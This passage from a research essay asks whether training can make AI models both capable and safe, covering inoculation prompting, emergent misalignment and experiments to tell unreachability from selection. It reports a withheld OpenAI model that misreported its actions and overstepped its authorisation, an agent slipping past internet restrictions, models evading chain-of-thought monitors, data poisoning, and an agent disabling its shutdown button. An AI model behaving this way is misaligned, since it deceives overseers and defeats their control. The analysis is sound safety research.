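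This is strong evidence for selection by data. The last three rows of the table use the same model, benign questions and answers, and number of training steps. They differ only in the sentence attached to the copies. That sentence lowered the medical rate from 59.1% to 12.8%. In each domain, the worst of the three seeds with this data did better than the best seed with generic safety data, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

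The everyday situations came from ordinary conversations and had nothing to do with security, law or medicine, yet they produced about three quarters of the improvement. The model seems to have learned mainly to answer the request and to give less weight to the situation around it. In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with mistakes about them. How closely protective examples must match the danger may therefore depend on the behaviour.

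The method also worked when only 10% of the fine-tuning set was bad advice. With generic safety data, 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3% of answers after a cue were misaligned, compared with 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1% with the matched copies.

### What brings an inoculated behaviour back

Matched examples help only if a developer can work out which contexts to match. This is difficult after inoculation prompting, as the truth-seeking prompt showed. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts bring the behaviour back. They inoculated 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models against five kinds of bad advice, then tried 18 system prompts. On average, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original inoculation prompt.

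For each system prompt, the team recorded the network's internal activations just before it began to answer. They then measured how closely these pointed in the same direction as the average activations on the inoculated training examples:

similarity = cos(h, μ) = (h · μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

Here h is the list of activations under the new prompt and μ is the average from training. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The similarity in meaning between the prompts' texts correlated less strongly with that rate, at 0.67 and 0.51.

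The gap was wider for a harmless behaviour, writing in capital letters. Activation similarity correlated strongly with how often the models used capitals (0.90 and 0.92), while text similarity had weak negative correlations (−0.24 and −0.19). The negative values probably arise because a prompt such as "Use lowercase only" closely resembles the training instruction in topic but has the opposite meaning.

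Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour, so these correlations do not establish a cause. Their measure could still help a developer screen many prompts with little compute, since it requires no answers, but it can only rank prompts that someone has already thought of. The results also suggest that a developer who looks for risky cues by reading the training data will miss some, because two prompts can look unrelated to a person yet put the network in a similar state.

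Once a developer knows which cue triggers misalignment, further training can weaken its effect. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from inoculated models without the inoculation prompt, then trained each model to give the same answers with the prompt present. Misalignment under the restored prompt fell to near zero in three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost much of their effect. Like ContextLift, this method trains the model on good answers in a context that had previously appeared only with bad ones. The test used the eight general questions, so it does not show whether the models still performed the narrow task.

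A developer might instead try to choose a cue that no ordinary prompt resembles. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a base model with 120 billion weights. Like Model Spec Midtraining, inoculation midtraining uses synthetic documents to influence what a model learns from later fine-tuning. The documents described AI systems that misbehave only in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented token. The team then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode. In some versions the advice was also in German or Shakespearean prose, a harmless trait that the team wanted the model to keep.

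Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. The rates on broader tests of misalignment were 17% and 41%. The writing styles carried over to other conversations, so the model had kept some of what the data taught and partly lost the rest. But prompts similar to those in the fine-tuning data still increased misalignment without the token, so an unusual token is evidently not enough to keep a behaviour inside its intended context. Ordinary inoculation prompting also did at least as well, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights.

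### The misaligned answers that remain

Mai and Kaczér read all 471 misaligned answers that the ContextLift models gave after a cue, across the three domains and three seeds. More than 90% were answers to three of the eight questions, in which a user feels bored, offers to grant a wish or is fed up with a husband. In most of them, the model responded to the cue instead of the question. For instance, if a user mentioned stomach pain and then complained of boredom, the model might give bad advice about the stomach pain.

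It is debatable whether such an answer is a failure. The model learned to give bad medical advice, and a user who mentions a medical problem may seem to be asking for medical advice. On prompts that no one could read as a request for advice in the domain, the rates were 2.5% for security, 3.3% for law and 10.6% for medicine. Only 13 of the 471 answers contained no vocabulary from the domain, and most of these made sweeping claims about men and women or expressed a wish for power. Much of the remainder may therefore come from an unclear boundary around the narrow task.

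If the standard allows misaligned answers to 3% of questions after a cue, the security model has the target combination, so changing the data alone can produce it. None of the three models meets the stricter standard of the original model's near-zero rate. The remaining errors could mean that the data still contain too few good answers in the right contexts, or that a model of this size cannot keep bad medical advice separate from its other behaviour. The steady improvement from generic to everyday to matched situations favours the first explanation, but it does not show that more or better examples would reduce the rate to zero.

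The tests also cover only one kind of cue, a sentence about the user's situation. ContextLift can counter only the contexts that appear in the fine-tuning prompts, so it offers no protection against an unrelated system prompt or an unfamiliar answer format. Mai and Kaczér also could not properly test it on insecure code, the case that started this research, because even without protection Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers only 5.3% of the time without a cue and 11.8% with one. Their results therefore do not show whether good answers in a Python template would remove the 25% rate of misaligned answers that Dubiński and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

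## Experiments that could tell the two explanations apart

Mai and Kaczér could trace most of the broad misalignment in their models to the data because better data removed it. A failure is harder to explain when nobody has yet produced the target combination, as with the small agents in Plaut's ToolEmu study, which became safer only by becoming less helpful. Five tests could help: constructing the combination by any gradient-based means, resuming ordinary training from there, examining the route between the ordinary and constructed solutions, repeating ordinary training with many seeds, and varying the data, model size and compute.

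### Constructing the combination

The most informative test tries to produce the combination by whatever gradient-based method seems most likely to work, even if no developer would use it in practice. For a small agent, the obvious method is imitation. The experimenter collects attempts from a larger model that is already safe and helpful, keeps those with full marks on both scales, and fine-tunes the small model to reproduce them. The larger model supplies only answers, not weights, so training doesn't start from a known solution.

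A well-designed attempt to produce the combination through gradient-based training should succeed if ordinary training merely doesn't select it, but every such attempt will fall short if no gradient-based training can reach it.

The success could be superficial, though, because a model that has imitated careful attempts may have learned only to ask a question before every action. This habit scores well on requests that lack a detail but is a nuisance when the request is already clear. The test set should therefore include tasks where the right response is to act at once.

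A failed construction is harder to interpret, but the model's performance on the training tasks can help explain it. If the model behaves well on those tasks but badly on new ones, it has probably memorized the examples and needs more varied training data. If it can't reproduce the behaviour even on the training tasks, the training was too weak or the model is too small.

### Resuming ordinary training

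The second test continues training the constructed model with the usual data and objective. In the image experiment of Liu and colleagues, plain gradient descent left a network close to a bad solution that it would never have found from a random start. A good combination might last in the same way. If it did, ordinary training could keep the combination and would have trouble only reaching it, as the selection explanation suggests.

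If the combination disappears, ordinary training pushes the model away from it. We would expect this whether the ordinary setup couldn't reach the combination or the usual data merely favoured something else. If the constructed solution has a higher ordinary training loss than the solution that replaces it, the data and objective favour the replacement. If the losses are equal, inductive bias must account for the preference.

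A behaviour can also last because the later training includes nothing that would change it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on photographs, 60% of which contained a small box whose position indicated the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 photographs without boxes. With one common learning rate, a fine-tuned network labelled 75.7% of box-free photographs correctly. But when they swapped the photograph and left the box in place, the network still chose the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. Training on box-free photographs had not penalised the network for using the box. Resumed training therefore has to include situations where the safe behaviour matters, and the experimenter should check that the same training changes other models.

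Rapid loss of a behaviour can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, then seemed to recover after only a few good examples. The researchers traced most of this effect to differences in response length. When they matched the lengths but kept the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Experimenters should match the length and format of the answers in the two stages before drawing conclusions from how long a behaviour lasts.

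### The route between two solutions

The third test asks what lies between the ordinary solution, with weights w₁, and the constructed one, with weights w₂. The simplest route is a straight line:

w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t w₂, for t from 0 to 1

The experimenter calculates the loss at many values of t. A barrier is a stretch where the loss rises above the straight line joining the losses at the two ends.

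Barriers on the straight line are common even between two ordinary networks. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports that halfway between two VGG-16 networks trained from different random starts, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

A curve can go around the barrier. Garipov's team used curves of the form

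w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)b + t²w₂

where b is a third set of weights that bends the route. To find b, they repeatedly picked a random t, calculated the loss at that point of the curve and moved b a short way in the direction that lowered it.

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is (x² + y² − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) passes through the origin, where the loss is 1. The quadratic Bézier curve with the same endpoints and control point b = (0, 2) passes above the origin, and the loss along it never exceeds 0.0625.

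In Garipov and colleagues' experiments, the loss and the test error stayed nearly constant along such curves. The networks on a curve still differed from one another, since averaging the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along lowered the error as much as averaging the predictions of the two endpoints. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also concludes that the points on these curves represent different functions, rather than the same function expressed with different weights.

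Testing for a low-loss path between the two solutions hardly separates the two explanations. We might expect such a path if training merely prefers one solution, and a high barrier on every path if the other is out of reach. But Lubana and colleagues state that a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions to the same task if the network has enough weights, even when the solutions work in completely different ways. They easily found such paths between networks that relied on the box and networks that did not. A low-loss path is therefore likely under either explanation.

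We learn more about how the solutions work from a barrier on the straight line between them. Lubana's team found no straight low-loss route between the two kinds of network, even after reordering the units of one to match the other. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found the same kind of barrier between language models that used a shortcut and ones that used grammar. But a barrier between two solutions doesn't block training, which starts somewhere else and may reach either one without crossing it.

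The loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to a solution may be a poor guide to how hard the network is to train. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, examined this line for seven kinds of network, found no significant obstacles and concluded that the tasks were relatively easy to optimize. But *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) reports networks whose loss rises along the line and which still train without significant difficulty. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) also recommends caution in judging the difficulty of a training problem from how the loss changes along the line.

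A failed search for a curve is also weak evidence, because the search may miss a low-loss path that exists. In some networks, certain solutions have no such path between them, and *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) constructs a two-layer example. But *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that earlier methods are not robust tools for exploring low-loss regions, and that its new algorithm finds paths in a wider range of architectures.

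The route test is still worth running when the ordinary and constructed models come from the same pretrained weights, because it takes little compute. The experimenter can measure safety and helpfulness at points along the line or curve and check whether any beats the trade-off. Such a point would count as a successful construction if the family of setups allows blending weights.

### Repeating ordinary training

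The fourth test changes only the random seed and counts how many runs succeed. One verified success shows that the combination is reachable by changing the seed alone. If none of 60 runs succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is about 4.9%, found by solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

An upper limit of 5% on the success rate does not show that a combination is unreachable. If a combination counts as reachable when at least 1 run in 100 produces it, a setup that just meets this threshold would still fail 60 times in a row with probability 0.99^60, or about 55%. Ruling out a 1% success rate at the 95% level takes 299 failures in a row. The selection explanation also allows for a setup that succeeds once in 10,000 runs, so both explanations predict a string of failures.

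The limit also applies only to that setup. Sixty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model provide little evidence even about a second pretraining run on the same text, since Chang and colleagues found that the particular run strongly affected which jailbreaks later worked on a model.

Chance can also produce false successes. If an agent's safety score varies by about 1 point from task to task, its average over 72 tasks has a standard error of about 0.12. An agent with a true average of 1.9 would then appear to reach 2.1 about one time in 20, and an experimenter who tries many seeds and keeps the best will often keep one that scored well by chance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of fine-tuning runs in which the run with the lower training loss was better aligned. The largest alignment difference they found in such pairs shrank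 steadily as they asked more test questions. Any apparent success therefore needs a second test on new tasks.

### Varying data, size and compute

The fifth test is to change one training ingredient at a time and measure the effect on the success rate. The selection explanation predicts that suitable data or a better objective will raise the rate, as in ContextLift, where changing one sentence in the added examples greatly reduced misalignment. If the combination is unreachable for the whole family, the rate will stay near zero whatever the experimenter changes.

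A moderate number of runs is enough to detect a large change. With 60 runs on each dataset, a difference as large as no successes on the old data and six on the new would arise less than 3% of the time if the true success rates were the same. Five successes on the new data would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

The experiments have to test changes that could plausibly matter. Zhang's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of its current solution. No run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The team notes that the runs may all have ended at the same minimum, or at different minima that all lead to broad misalignment. Every schedule used the same data, so the experiment didn't test what better data would have done.

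Tests of model size need similar care. A larger model with ordinary training may have the same problem, so a fair test would train it on the data that seem most likely to work. Plaut found that Llama 3.1 scored 0.90 for safety with 8 billion weights and 0.98 with 70 billion, as graded by GPT-5 mini. Larger models have usually seen different pretraining text too, so an improvement could come from the size or the text.

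### How many directions training needs

Success rates are a crude measure when they are all zero or all 100%. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, used a finer one. Ordinary training can move a network with D weights in D independent directions. Larsen's team allowed it to move in only d directions, chosen at random:

w = w₀ + Aθ

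Here w₀ stands for the starting weights, each of the d columns of A is a random vector of length 1, and θ is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training changes only θ.

As d increases, the share of runs that reach a given loss jumps from almost none to almost all. The threshold training dimension is the smallest d at which most runs succeed, and Larsen's team required 90%. For small image networks with roughly 20,000 to 270,000 weights, the threshold was a small fraction of the number of weights. It was higher for lower target losses, and for these harder targets it fell when the team first trained all the weights for a few steps.

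Geometry explains the sharp jump. In three dimensions, two random lines usually miss each other, while a line and a plane usually meet, because their dimensions add up to three. In the same way, d random directions usually lead to a low-loss region if d plus the region's effective dimension, as seen from the starting point, is at least D. A large or nearby region has a high effective dimension. For a bowl-shaped loss, Larsen's team approximates it as

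Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

where rᵢ is how far the region extends in direction i and R is the distance from the start to the bottom of the bowl.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the low-loss region extends 10 units in 900 directions and 0.1 units in the other 100. From a distance of 1 unit, each wide direction adds about 0.99 and each narrow one about 0.01, for a total of about 892. Training then needs roughly 1,000 − 892 = 108 random directions. From a distance of 10 units, each wide direction adds 0.5, and training needs about 550 random directions. This approximation is rough and tends to overstate the number needed.

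To apply this to safety, an experimenter could measure the threshold for a low loss on capability, then the threshold for low losses on both capability and safety. The second threshold can't be lower, since any weights that meet both conditions also meet the first. If the first threshold were 100 directions and the second 120, weights that meet both conditions would be nearly as easy to find as weights with a low loss on capability. If the second were several thousand, weights that meet both would be a much smaller target from that starting point. Repeating the comparison for more capable models would show whether the gap widens.

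Ordinary training may be able to reach a solution even when the threshold is high. Larsen and colleagues also tried directions taken from an earlier full training run, and between 20 and 60 of these were enough to match its accuracy. So random directions can make a solution look much harder to find than it is for ordinary training. A failed run may also mean that the optimizer missed a solution that was there, so the measured success rate is only an approximate lower limit on how often one exists. The method is also computationally demanding. Larsen's team stopped at 4,096 directions, and using that many for a model with 7 billion weights would require about 29 trillion random numbers.

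### Causes to rule out first

Some problems unrelated to training can produce the same scores as an unreachable combination. For example, the two scores may overlap by definition. Under ToolEmu's original grading instructions, helpfulness essentially meant completing the task safely, so an agent that became safer could score higher on helpfulness without completing more tasks. Plaut removed the references to safety before running his experiments. The opposite mistake is a safety score that falls whenever an agent acts, which would create a trade-off that no training could remove. The experimenter can check for either mistake by writing an ideal attempt at each task and confirming that it earns full marks on both scales.

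The agent may also lack information. ToolEmu's safety grader is given a list of each task's missing details and potential risks, but the agent is not. This is fair as long as the agent can find what it needs with its tools or by asking. If it can't, failure is due to the task's design, and the experimenter should add the information or drop the task.

A model may be too small to express the combination. An experimenter can test this by describing the careful procedure in the prompt, such as telling the agent to look up the patient's records and contact the doctor before changing a dose. If the agent then succeeds, its weights already support most of the required skill, and training should mainly have to make it use the skill unprompted. If it fails even with instructions and after imitation training, the experimenter can next try a larger model.

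A success may also disappear under new prompts. Similarly, in conditional misalignment, bad behaviour stayed hidden until a cue appeared. The tests should therefore include unfamiliar tools, system prompts and answer formats. On ToolEmu, the experimenter should also change the model that simulates the tools, since an agent could have adapted to patterns in that model's outputs.

### A proposed follow-up on ToolEmu

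This study is a proposal and has no results. It would apply the tests to Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the four models that Plaut trained. Qwen 3 32B would score the training data, and GPT-5 mini would grade the trained models. GPT-5 mini graded the untrained model 1.81 for helpfulness and 1.08 for safety.

The target would be a helpfulness score of at least 1.8 and a safety score of at least 2.1 on tasks left out of training. To reach it, the agent has to become about 1 point safer without becoming less helpful. In Plaut's runs with these graders, safety training lowered helpfulness by about 0.4 points for each point of safety gained, which would leave the model with a helpfulness score of about 1.4. Four OpenAI models met the target without further training, but none of the 19 open-weight models did.

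| Group | Training | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Joint DPO with Plaut's rule for choosing pairs | 60 |
| Revised pairs | Joint DPO on the same number of pairs, chosen by a better rule | 60 |
| Imitation | Fine-tuning on attempts with full marks on both scales | 10 |
| Imitation control | Fine-tuning on randomly chosen attempts by the same models | 10 |
| Resumed training | Helpfulness training after imitation | 10 |
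| Resumed control | Safety training, then the same helpfulness training | 10 |
| Larger model | Imitation with Qwen 2.5 32B | 10 |

The better rule would lower the required average gap from 2 points to 1.5, which would include the comparisons that Plaut's joint pairs left out. It would also require a preferred attempt to score at least 2 on each scale, so a reckless success could no longer be preferred.

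Unlike Plaut's study, the follow-up would keep the task split fixed within each group and vary only the order of the examples and the initial values of LoRA's added matrices. It would then repeat a few runs on other splits to check that the result doesn't depend on one set of tasks.

The resumed control matters because Plaut's helpfulness training had little effect, even on models that safety training had made unhelpful. The follow-up would need stronger helpfulness training, perhaps by having models imitate successful attempts whether or not they were safe. If this training failed to restore helpfulness in the control group, then finding that the combination survived in the other group would not help tell the two explanations apart.

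| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The original pairs succeed in some runs | The combination is reachable with new seeds, and Plaut's three seeds were too few to show it |
| The original pairs fail and the revised pairs succeed | The choice of pairs caused the trade-off |
| Both sets of pairs fail and imitation succeeds | The combination is reachable, but DPO on these pairs does not select it |
| Imitation and its control succeed equally often | The combination is reachable, but selecting attempts with full marks is not the reason |
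| Imitation succeeds only on the training tasks | The model has memorized them, and the study needs more tasks |
| Imitation fails with 7 billion weights and succeeds with 32 billion | The smaller model cannot express the combination or cannot learn it from these data |
| Resumed training removes the combination but restores helpfulness in the control | The combination is reachable, but ordinary helpfulness training selects against it |
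| Every group fails | Unreachability becomes more likely for these models and methods |

The study looks feasible in terms of compute. Plaut reports about 20 GPU-hours for each training run, including evaluation, and about 400 GPU-days for all his experiments. The groups with the smaller model would need 170 runs, counting the resumed control twice for its two stages, or about 140 GPU-days. If each run with the larger model took five times as much compute, the total would be about 180 GPU-days. The study would also need compute to generate more attempts with full marks, because the four OpenAI models made only 576 attempts in total and half of the tasks have to be kept for testing.

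If every group failed, the next step would be to add examples and train all the weights. Reinforcement learning that rewards safety and helpfulness together would also be worth trying before anyone attributed the failure to the model, because neither DPO nor imitation lets the model learn from its own attempts.

### When failures become convincing

Another setup could succeed no matter how many have failed, and it need not look very different from them. For example, the full parity function is learnable from initial weights of +1 and −1, but thousands of failed runs from Gaussian initial weights would provide no evidence about that.

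A convincing experimental case for unreachability, like a proof, would have to show that the model can learn the capability and the behaviour separately and can express both together. Finding weights that have both through gradient-based training would refute the claim, so they would have to come from another method, such as building them by hand, as researchers have done for parity. Nobody knows how to do this in general for a language model, and without such weights, a failure to train both could always mean that the model is too small.

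The attempts should also include the strongest ones that sceptics can propose. If the success rate stayed at zero as the experimenter increased the data, model size and compute, that would be evidence that the combination is out of reach. If it rose from 0% to 2% and then to 10%, the combination would be reachable but would require more of these resources.

The strongest additional evidence would be a measured cause of the failures that predicts new ones. Training fails on parity because the gradient is nearly uninformative. For a trade-off between capability and safety, a researcher could measure how much the gradient for safe behaviour differs between examples that call for different actions, and check whether that difference shrinks as the model becomes more capable. If it did, and if the measurement predicted whether untried setups would fail or succeed, the failures would begin to support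 a general claim.

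## What each explanation implies for alignment strategy

A developer whose agent keeps failing a safety test usually has to decide what to change before knowing why it fails. If no available training can make the agent both capable and safe, better data won't be enough, and the developer has to find another training method, accept less capability or control the agent from outside. If training can produce such an agent but seldom does, smaller changes may work, such as better examples, more accurate rewards, a different starting model or more thorough tests.

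### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which training setups cannot reach the combination. If no choice of data or objective produces it, the developer can still change the architecture, the optimizer, the initial weights or the order of the training stages. The change needed can be small but hard to guess, like the change of initial weights that makes the full parity function learnable.

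If no affordable training works, a hospital could still use an agent that drafts changes to a patient's dosage but has no tool for entering them. A nurse would approve and enter each change. This makes the system safer without changing the model, but the agent saves the hospital less time.

A developer who thinks a combination of capability and safety is unreachable, when training has only failed to select it, may give up capability unnecessarily. For example, a developer who took Huang and colleagues' 2025 results on safety and reasoning as final might have released a weaker model or begun work on a new architecture. A year later, rewriting the safety data avoided much of the capability loss.

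A developer who wrongly assumes that the right data exist may waste money training new versions until one passes the safety test, and an unsafe version can pass by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Repeated attempts also favour models that recognise the test and behave safely only during it. A test that was not used in the search would catch most of the versions that passed by luck, but it might miss a model that recognises tests in general.

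### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, after the model fell short in internal safety tests. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done.

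*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Mint's reprint of the Wall Street Journal's article, reports that the model could complete harder tasks without human help than OpenAI's earlier models. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it proceeded without asking permission. At times it also used external tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult.

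Both explanations are compatible with this failure. If training rewarded finished tasks and graders seldom checked whether the agent had permission for each step, overstepping a limit or leaving a failed step out of the final report would often have raised the reward. Training would then have favoured both habits, even if better rewards could have produced a persistent and careful agent. But persistence and overreach may also be hard to separate. An agent that learns to get around obstacles may treat a permission check as another obstacle, and perhaps no training available to OpenAI can teach it the difference. The agent might also have overstepped because users did not specify which tools it could use.

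The trade-off that Jain described does not settle the question. An agent might estimate how likely the user is to approve of a step and go ahead if the estimate is above a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some unauthorized steps but leaves more tasks unfinished, so the developer has to choose a point on a trade-off curve. More accurate estimates would reduce both problems, but the developer can't tell from the curve alone whether further training would improve the estimates.

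OpenAI's plans make more sense if selection was the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This plan would fail if no further training could make that base model both capable and safe.

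The next release provides some evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later and described it as its most capable model for complex professional projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

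GPT-6.2's results suggest that some of GPT-6.1's problems were not an inevitable result of greater capability, though part of the honesty problem seems to have remained. The evidence is limited because GPT-6.2 may be less persistent than GPT-6.1, and outsiders cannot compare the two. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

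OpenAI did not need to know why GPT-6.1 misled users about its actions before withholding it. That behavior made the model unsafe to release, whether or not different training could have prevented it.

### If capable and harmful systems are only unselected

The link between capability and safety would protect us only if no training could produce a system that is both capable and harmful. In that case, anyone who tried to make a capable model harmful would also make it less capable.

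At current levels of capability, the evidence is against any such protection. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, offers little protection because fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. An attacker may not need the weights, since as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts.

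A coupling between capability and safety could in principle appear only in systems much more capable than today's, but anyone relying on it would have to explain why it is absent now.

Whether a harmful combination is reachable also depends on the attacker's resources. Someone with downloaded weights, a few hundred examples and one rented processor can use only a small range of training setups, and a developer can try to ensure that none of them produces the harmful combination. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data may achieve this better than later safety training, because the attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge as well as undo its refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than methods applied after pretraining. Filtering also seems to work better against complex abilities, such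 as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

To remove an ability completely, a filter has to find almost all of the relevant documents. If 100,000 documents help to teach a dangerous skill, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 1,000, and it is hard to know in advance whether a model could learn the skill from those. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may also infer harmful information from harmless text. If the ability survives, the developer has to adjust the data and pay to train the model again. *Position* also cites an argument that filtering can make a model harder to control, because it leaves the model with poorly developed representations of the behaviour that developers want to prevent.

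Filtering training data helps less when a dangerous ability is also valuable. A model that programs well is useful both to software companies and to people who attack computer systems. It is also unclear which documents to remove to stop an agent from overstepping its authority, since this depends more on how the agent uses its abilities than on specialised knowledge.

### Capability control as a separate goal

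Siddiqui and colleagues propose that developers treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They define alignment as following human intentions and values, and the right answer often depends on context. A detailed account of how a poison works may suit a medical student but not someone planning a murder. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control instead sets limits that apply in every context, such as a ban on detailed guidance for making a human pathogen more lethal.

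A developer can impose these limits through the training data, through changes to the model's weights or internal representations, or through safeguards around the finished system, such as input and output filters, chain-of-thought monitors, and restrictions on tools. Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses a capability, so a determined attacker can still bring it out. Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove it, although unlearned knowledge often returns.

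They recommend combining all three kinds of control because each can fail. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. If any disguise that defeats one safeguard also defeats the other two, one in ten gets through. A single safeguard is also more likely to fail against repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that, against models released by July 2025, attackers who planted instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and at least one of 50 would succeed about 97% of the time.

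An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how one safeguard can compensate when another fails. According to Mint, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and a new monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes. But greater capability may weaken this kind of protection. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests.

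External safeguards can help even if training cannot produce a model that is both capable and safe. The other parts of the proposal depend on training being able to produce a model with high general ability but without a particular dangerous skill. This seems plausible for skills that require specialised knowledge, but much less plausible for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

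Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment, causes most of the performance loss known as the safety tax. Their main evidence is that models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones. But Plaut's agents became less helpful after training on careful behaviour that involved no forbidden subjects, so alignment can apparently reduce performance too. Measuring each effect would require separate training runs, whereas developers usually train for both goals together.

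### Corrigibility and goal-directed competence

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that competence at pursuing goals works against corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown. They set out the problem in a 2015 paper with Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong.

For example, an agent might receive 100 points for finishing a project and none if its operators shut it down first. There is a 10% chance that they will press the shutdown button, and the agent loses 1 point if it disables the button. The agent earns 0.9 × 100 = 90 points on average if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it, so an agent that maximizes its average score disables the button.

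Rewarding shutdown creates new problems. If the agent receives 120 points when the operators press the button, it does best by provoking them to press it. If it receives exactly 100, it has no reason to disable the button, but also no reason to spend even 1 point repairing it if it breaks.

Yudkowsky later compared training a highly intelligent system to be corrigible with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn this exception on its training problems, but he expected the exception to fail on very different problems because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned. This is consistent with his defence of the orthogonality thesis, since a corrigible superintelligence could be possible even if current training cannot produce one.

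The strong form of the claim is that no gradient-based training would produce a highly competent, goal-directed system that remains corrigible in unfamiliar situations. This depends on the reachability explanation. A weaker form depends only on selection, because training on long tasks rewards an agent for overcoming obstacles, and an operator who wants to shut it down is an obstacle. If the weaker form is right, developers can counter this pressure with examples of accepting shutdown in enough different situations. Success on such examples would give developers false confidence if the strong form is right.

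The button example does not establish the strong form, because it describes an agent that maximizes a fixed score, and a trained network need not work that way. Soares and Yudkowsky's failure to find a satisfactory design is also limited evidence, just as a series of failed training runs would be. In Anthropic's study of model specs, Qwen3-32B learned not to resist being replaced, at least in tests. This does not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim is about far more capable systems in situations far from their training.

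Researchers could look for the predicted conflict by training increasingly capable agents to accept shutdown and testing them on unfamiliar tasks. The strong form predicts that corrigibility will eventually fail on those tasks no matter how much training the agents get. If the weaker form is right, training on more varied examples should keep restoring it.

### Whether capabilities or alignment generalize further

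Soares and Yudkowsky also expect capabilities to generalize further than alignment, so that a system in unfamiliar situations remains competent after it has stopped behaving as intended. One argument for this view is that training rewards capability more directly than alignment. Better reasoning helps with almost any objective, including a badly specified one, whereas good values help only when the training rewards them accurately. A capable model may also do just as well by appearing to have good values.

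Capable agents can also correct mistakes in their abilities more easily than mistakes in their values. A failed simulation may show an agent that it calculated the load on a bridge wrongly, but no comparable failure reveals that it has learned to flatter its users. The agent may notice the habit, but whether it tries to stop depends on the values it already has.

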